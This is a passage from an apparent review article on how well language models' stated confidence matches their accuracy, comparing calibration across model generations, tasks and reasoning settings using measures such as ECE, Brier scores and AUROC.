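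GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence with both clean and buried documents, and about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's answers in the same range averaged 94.5% confidence with clean documents, and 94.8% of them were right. With buried documents, they averaged 93.5% confidence, and 88.9% were right.

Sol's average confidence was 98% on both the charts and the documents, but it looks well calibrated on the charts and very overconfident on the documents. This is close to the extreme form of the hard-easy effect. Fable 5's average confidence also varied little, staying between 88% and 92% while its accuracy ranged from 97% to 81%, so it was underconfident on the charts and overconfident on the buried documents. Its advantage over Sol comes partly from its lower average confidence.

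Fable 5's stated confidence also better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. On buried documents, it was right 89% of the time when it stated at least 90% confidence, and 62% of the time when it stated less. By this simple measure, Qwen3.8-Max did better still, at 93% and 43%. Sol stated less than 90% confidence in only five answers, too few for this split to help users find its other mistakes.

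The six models gave a confidence of 80 or more for 120 of their 167 wrong answers to the buried questions (72%). But the automatic grader inflated that share, because it checked for an expected string of text and could mark a correct date or company name wrong if it was in another format. When Sánchez had an AI system provisionally regrade the answers, the share fell to about 50%. Neither percentage is exact, but the models made many confident mistakes under both gradings.

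Grading errors probably don't explain most of Sol's or Gemini's overconfidence. A stricter correction, which only accepted different formats for dates, amounts and names, changed 46 of roughly 1,470 answers from wrong to right. This raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, much less than the overconfidence gaps of 15 to 21 points. Sánchez also found that 2 of the 41 questions were defective. With so few questions, each model's accuracy is uncertain by 7 or 8 points in either direction.

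The audit covers only one current model per developer, so it cannot show whether any of them improved on its predecessor. It does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different confidence. On the buried questions, Sol and Fable 5 were within two points of each other in accuracy, but their average stated confidence differed by almost ten points.

### Estimates before and after a test

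People usually learn something about their ability by attempting a task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and chatbots do this. In three of their five studies, participants estimated how many questions they would get right, answered them without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. The tasks were naming hand-drawn sketches, answering obscure trivia and answering questions about life at an unnamed university.

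| Task and participant | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20): people | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
| Sketches: GPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |
| Trivia (22): people | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| Trivia: GPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
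| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |
| University (30): people | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 |
| University: GPT-4o | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 |
| University: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 |
| University: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 |
| University: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 |

People lowered their estimates after all three tasks, while the chatbots raised theirs in eight of ten cases. The worst was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which named fewer than one of 20 sketches but afterwards estimated its score at more than 14 out of 20.

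The headline result leaves out an exception, Claude Haiku 3.5, which lowered its estimate both times and ended up closer to its real score each time. But lowering an estimate isn't always an improvement. On the trivia, people started out about right and finished underconfident, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 started out too low and was right to raise its estimate.

Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's own account of the research, says the team used updated versions of the chatbots over two years (actually November 2023 to March 2025) and takes this as a sign that overconfidence persisted across models. That inference is fair, but the results can't show whether the problem grew or shrank, because the team changed the task each time it changed the models.

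The task affects how overconfident a model appears. Two of the studies tested GPT-4o, and its final estimate was 15 percentage points too high on the trivia and 22 points too high on the university questions. Haiku 3.5's was 2 points too high on the trivia and 11 points too high on the university questions. Each model seemed 7 to 9 points more overconfident on the university questions, even though its version was the same for both tasks.

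### Three texts and two generations of GPT

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons of an old and a recent OpenAI model. Six models read three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and tried to match them to their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. In the basic version of the task, GPT-4o was right 25% of the time with 86% confidence, a gap of +0.60 when calculated from the unrounded figures. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with 64% confidence, a gap of +0.01.

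About 38 points of that improvement came from higher accuracy and 22 from lower confidence. Sol's percentages still did not help to identify its mistakes, as their correlation with correctness was −0.015. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, had a gap of +0.65, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 0.27.

There were more than a thousand sessions, but they all used the same three texts, so the results show very precisely how a model responds to those texts and almost nothing about how it would respond to others. Lee also chose the texts because the youngest author wrote the most formal answer, so a model that associates formality with age will fail every time. With three ordinary texts, GPT-4o might have looked well calibrated. Lee therefore presents the work as a case study and warns against treating the figures as typical.

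### Forecasts and other probabilities

Forecasting avoids the problem of memorised answers if the event happens after the model's training. Two of the studies by Cash and colleagues used forecasts, and they tested the oldest models. In late 2023, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 predicted the winners of American football games with 66.4% accuracy, and its predicted accuracy was 67.1%. In March 2024, Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners of nine Academy Awards fifteen times. It got an average of 6.13 right, and its average estimate of its own score was also 6.13.

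These early models were therefore nearly perfectly calibrated on average, but they were poor at distinguishing their correct predictions from their wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.55 for ChatGPT's football predictions and 0.58 for Gemini's awards predictions, little better than chance (0.5). A forecaster can be well calibrated on average by knowing that favourites win about two thirds of football games, without knowing which games will be upsets.

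*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested newer models on a different task, estimating the probability that each of a set of large cancer trials would be completed. About 75% of the trials were completed, while the models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, much better than the 0.193 for always forecasting the base rate.

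DeepSeek scored 0.223, worse than the base rate. It answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. In a subset of trials that was run repeatedly, its answer switched between 0% and 100% for about a fifth of them. Fitting a simple correction curve to its forecasts improved the score to 0.148, so the forecasts contained some useful information despite being too extreme. Temperature scaling had a similar effect on Anthropic's chat models in 2022. The paper's title points to another problem, that a model may recall a trial's outcome instead of forecasting it.

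In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave probabilities that were too low when they judged claims based on scientific evidence. Both had worse Brier scores than a constant guess of 50%, although they separated true claims from false ones better than chance. Telling them that half of the claims were true helped somewhat.

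The paper describes these models as underconfident, but giving a claim too low a probability is different from having too little confidence in one's own answer. A model that gives a true claim a probability of 10% is in effect 90% confident that the claim is false, which is far too confident in the usual sense. The same applies to low forecasts about cancer trials. Neither result contradicts the finding that models overstate their confidence in answers they have written.

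### The same model on different tests

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average when it read charts and matched texts to authors, but 16 to 19 points overconfident when it answered questions from documents. Fable 5 ranged from 27 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident. These differences within a single model are as large as many differences between generations. Comparing an old model on one test with a new model on another is therefore almost worthless, even if both tests use stated confidence.

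The change in Claude Sonnet's calibration across several generations also depends on the test. From version 4 to version 4.6, its ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.096 on ConfidenceBench but rose from 0.084 to 0.102 when it acted as a judge. Its accuracy rose by 11 points on ConfidenceBench and stayed the same in the judging task, which probably explains some of the contrast. Accuracy gains can't explain all the progress in the Claude family, because Opus 4.6 halved its ECE with almost no gain in accuracy.

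Only the Gemini Pro line improved in both tests that compare generations, but it remained very confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence in its answers from clean documents averaged 99.9%, while 85% of those answers were right. Such a model can still get a good mark for calibration, as a test of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, shows. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning questions. A model gained points equal to its stated confidence for each right answer and lost them for each wrong one. Gemini came first with 13,795 points, which they interpret as good calibration. But it got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have earned 13,800 points by stating 100% confidence every time.

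So far, the results are best for Anthropic's larger models, mixed for OpenAI's and poor for DeepSeek's. There is much less evidence on small models. Flash-Lite did badly, but GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano had Brier scores of 0.131 and 0.133 on ConfidenceBench, not much worse than the full GPT-5's.

None of these tests measures the calibration penalty, because none includes a base model. A better base model, a change in post-training or both could explain why Opus 4.6's percentages are more accurate than Opus 4.5's. Post-training is a plausible cause, given how much one warning in a prompt can change a model's confidence.

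ffrench-Constant and colleagues suggest extending ConfidenceBench to open models and comparing stated confidence with token probabilities. If someone also ran the base versions of those models, the same 200 questions could measure the penalty. Token probabilities would be the better basis for that comparison, since base models are so poor at writing percentages.

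## Whether reasoning before answering improves calibration

Most leading models released since late 2024 are reasoning models, while earlier chat models answered at once or after a few sentences. A newer model could therefore be better calibrated just because it reasons first. Comparisons of reasoning and chat models on the same questions, and of single models with reasoning switched on and off, suggest that some reasoning usually helps a model recognise which of its answers are right, but that more reasoning adds little and sometimes makes the model worse at this.

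### Guessing when people will die

Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered study of eleven models on six question sets. Five of the sets are existing tests of trivia, science, logic, reading and spotting false answers. The researchers created the sixth, LifeEval, to vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

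A typical LifeEval question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. The sex, starting age and margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) vary across questions.

There is no real person behind the question, so the team scores each guess with US Social Security life tables. Let $S_i$ be the chance of surviving from the starting age to age $i$, and $q_i$ the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. A guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years has the score

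$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

If the tables show that 35% of such men die between 73 and 83, a guess of 78 with a five-year margin scores 35%, which is also the ideal stated confidence. The best possible guesses would score 56.8% on average. All eleven models scored between 48% and 55%, so differences in accuracy hardly affect the comparison.

| Model | Label in the study | Mean score | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
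|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
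| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The last column gives the slope of the hard-easy effect, which is how much overconfidence rises for each one-point drop in the best possible score. A model that guesses well but always states the same confidence has a slope of 1, because every point lost in accuracy becomes a point of overconfidence. Claude Haiku 3 behaved almost exactly this way. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models, so the reasoning models lowered their confidence much more as the questions got harder.

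The effect was still large with all the models pooled. With a one-year margin, they stated 34% confidence when their chance of being right was about 10%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 81% confidence when their chance was 92%.

### Which of these models really reasoned

The reasoning models all date from 2025, while most of the chat models are older and some are much smaller, so LifeEval alone can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

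The team may also have mislabeled some models as chat or reasoning models. On 86 logic questions from a law school admission test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a chat model, got 97% right, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, labeled reasoning models, got only 42% and 45%. The other three reasoning models got at least 95%, and the other chat models got 29% to 38%. Flash reasons by default, but the two Claude models do so only when a developer turns on extended thinking. The team ran every model except o3 at temperature 0, which Anthropic does not allow with extended thinking, so the Claude models probably wrote only the short explanation that the prompt requested.

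With Flash counted as a reasoning model and both Claude Sonnets as chat models, the average ECE on LifeEval becomes 0.046 for reasoning models and 0.129 for chat models. The gap is smaller but still clear. Under this grouping, Claude Sonnet 3.7's ECE of 0.040 is evidence that a 2025 model could be well calibrated on this task without reasoning at length.

The closest comparison is between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model. R1's ECE was 0.031 and V3's was 0.124. But R1 often seemed to use memorized values from the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4 inspected the written explanations for the team and found strong evidence of specific table values in 72% of R1's answers, 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50% of o3's, compared with under 1% of V3's. A model can calculate the right confidence from memorized tables, but most questions don't allow such a calculation. On answers without such evidence,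 the reasoning models still had a lower average ECE (0.044 against 0.133), but only 35 to 45 answers remained for each of R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

The advantage was smaller on most of the other question sets. The models that the study labels as reasoning and chat models had average ECEs of 0.06 and 0.07 on science questions, 0.14 and 0.16 on reading comprehension, and 0.10 and 0.12 on true-or-false trivia. The difference was large only on the logic questions (0.19 against 0.40), where the models that reasoned were also far more accurate.

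In the test of spotting false answers, the prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier one, although about half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 was much worse at doubting these answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. It stated 96% confidence on average and had an ECE of 0.45, the worst of all eleven models, while Sonnet 3.7 stated 60% and had an ECE of 0.08.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

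*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison between six open reasoning models and chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B, can answer with or without reasoning, so the weights are identical. The tests included two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where reasoning hardly changes accuracy. The models chose from ten confidence levels, such as "Likely (0.6–0.7)".

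The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test. That count is a little uncertain because the main tables give identical figures for Qwen3 and another model, QwQ, which is probably a copying error. In the appendix's separate results for Qwen3, reasoning lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 when the model chose only a phrase, without the percentages, while accuracy rose by 2.5 points.

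The benefit depended on how the models expressed their confidence. The next table shows averages over one pair from each of the four families, first for confidence expressed in phrases and then for confidence expressed as a number such as 0.95.

| Questions and format | ECE, chat | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, chat | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, phrase | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.726 | 0.781 |
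| TriviaQA, number | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.736 | 0.822 |
| NonambigQA, phrase | 0.287 | 0.228 | 0.677 | 0.733 |
| NonambigQA, number | 0.332 | 0.349 | 0.670 | 0.769 |

On the harder NonambigQA set, the ECE advantage disappeared when the models wrote a number. But discrimination was better with reasoning for all four pairs, on both sets and in both formats. Reasoning therefore helped the models distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones, but the numbers they wrote were not always better calibrated. This matters for most of the tests in earlier sections, which asked for a plain percentage.

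### Where the benefit comes from

Yoon and colleagues also edited the reasoning of one model, a Qwen2.5 32B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They removed one element at a time, gave the model the edited text and asked for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on NonambigQA:

| Reasoning the model received | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
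| Without the explicit assessment of its confidence | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised ECE the most, even though accuracy stayed the same. This also removed most expressions of doubt, so the effects of the two edits overlap. Having the model explicitly assess its confidence made little difference to ECE. The model seems to base its stated confidence largely on how much trouble it had with the question, as recorded in its reasoning.

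This also explains why ordinary chat models can benefit. Three of them became better calibrated on both sets of factual questions when the team showed them a few examples of such reasoning. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, improved most, with its ECE on NonambigQA falling from 0.338 to 0.126. The text a reasoning model writes before answering may therefore partly offset the overconfidence that correctness-only rewards encourage.

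### More reasoning gives mixed results

Making a model reason longer affects calibration much less than having it reason at all. Yoon and colleagues extended the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" at the end, and calibration did not reliably improve. On ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

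The best-known evidence that longer reasoning harms calibration comes from *Reasoning about Uncertainty* by Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five question sets, using four prompts that asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The models were overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on MMLU and an easy science test, where they got over 90% right, and badly calibrated on SimpleQA, where they got under 40%. The study included no chat models, so it can't show whether reasoning caused the overconfidence.

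The team also compared low, medium and high reasoning effort for Claude and o3-mini. More effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average across the two models and all five question sets, although the paper's summary emphasises growing overconfidence. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence must have risen by about 5 points, roughly half as much as their accuracy. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more, so the extra reasoning did make the models more overconfident on that set.

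Mei and colleagues support their conclusion with the questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, on which calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because calibration error on such questions would also rise for a perfectly calibrated model whose accuracy improved. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right at low effort, with a stated confidence of 50% on each, and 80% right at high effort, with a stated confidence of 80%. It is calibrated at both levels, but on the questions it gets wrong both times, its confidence rises by 30 points, and so does its calibration error, because its accuracy on them is zero.

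Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The model had to guess whether climate scientists had assigned a statement low, medium, high or very high confidence. Its tendency to guess too high rose from 6% without reasoning to 21% with a budget of 384 tokens. However, the experiment did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers. A model that guesses "high" when the scientists wrote "medium" has misjudged the evidence, but it could still assign low confidence to that guess.

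*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests models on questions from prediction markets, also attributes poor calibration to reasoning. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort had an ECE of 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. These models come from different developers, so factors other than reasoning could explain the difference.

### Asking a model to check its reasoning

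Mei and colleagues also had a model review its own work. In a new session, they gave it the question, its earlier reasoning and its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The model could not change the answer. They used one neutral prompt and two in which they asked the model to identify flaws.

The neutral review slightly increased average ECE, while the two critical reviews reduced it. Most of the improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated model overall before the review, became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence almost doubled.

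On one chemistry question, o3-mini and Claude both answered wrongly, with 95% and 90% confidence respectively. When asked to find flaws, o3-mini noted gaps in its argument and lowered its confidence to 75%, while Claude found no significant flaws and raised its confidence to 95%. A review can help only if the model finds a flaw in its reasoning, or at least lowers its confidence when asked to look for one.

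The method resembles moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, which improved calibration in the models Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. However, the model's input here also includes the argument for the answer, and a persuasive but mistaken argument could reduce the benefit.

### Tasks where reasoning can reveal a mistake

Reasoning should help most when working through a question exposes errors. It can reveal that a calculation gives two different results, but it can't supply an obscure date the model never learned. The SimpleQA and GPQA results of Mei and colleagues fit this explanation, as do those of *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), in which models graded students' answers. The reasoning version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a lower ECE than the ordinary version on complex chemistry explanations (0.142 against 0.197), but a higher one on two sets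 of short answers (0.161 against 0.126, and 0.198 against 0.132). Changing the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its ECE by at most 0.009.

*HalluWorld* (2026) found a similar split in error rates, though it did not measure confidence. Extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions whose answers were in the supplied text, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. When a model has to predict a chain of events, a longer chain gives it more chances to produce a plausible but false step.

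Logic problems are a difficult case for this explanation, since a model ought to be able to check its work on them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving a problem. Solving it often improved calibration, but on logic Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Part of the change in ECE could arise because the two questions differ. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before thinking concerns whether the model can solve the problem, while confidence afterwards concerns one particular answer. Even so, solving a problem should help a model judge its answer, but Claude did worse on both measures.

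*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Across nine reasoning models, effort had no significant effect on how often the ranges contained the truth. The comparison is a little rough because models answered different numbers of questions at different effort levels. For example, DeepSeek's model ran out of tokens on 89% of questions at low effort.

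LifeEval also concerns population statistics, yet the reasoning models it tested were nearly calibrated. Its uncertainty is about when a particular person will die, and published tables give the probabilities. Hobor and colleagues chose figures that do not appear word for word in published sources, so a good range depends on how well the model can estimate its own error. Reasoning can help a model calculate with known probabilities without improving that estimate. The format may matter too, because models in LifeEval had to give the probability that an answer fell within a fixed margin, while those tested by Hobor and colleagues had to give a range for a fixed probability. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), which also required ranges, more reasoning effort generally improved numerical forecasts, but only modestly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and minimally for GPT-5.1.

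### How much reasoning explains about newer models

Turning on reasoning can affect calibration as much as moving to a newer generation. It cut Qwen3 32B's ECE on TriviaQA by 0.090, while Claude Sonnet's ECE on ConfidenceBench fell by 0.073 from version 4 to version 4.6. A comparison in which only the newer model reasons could therefore show a substantial improvement even if the developer had done nothing else to improve calibration.

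But a switch to reasoning can't explain all the changes. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3 and GPT-5 stated lower confidence than o1, and all three models reasoned before answering.

None of these comparisons shows whether reasoning reduces the calibration penalty. Token probabilities, the best measure for base models, stop being useful once a model has reasoned before answering. Researchers could instead let both the base and chat-tuned versions reason, sample many answers from each, and compare the rate of agreement among each version's answers with their accuracy.
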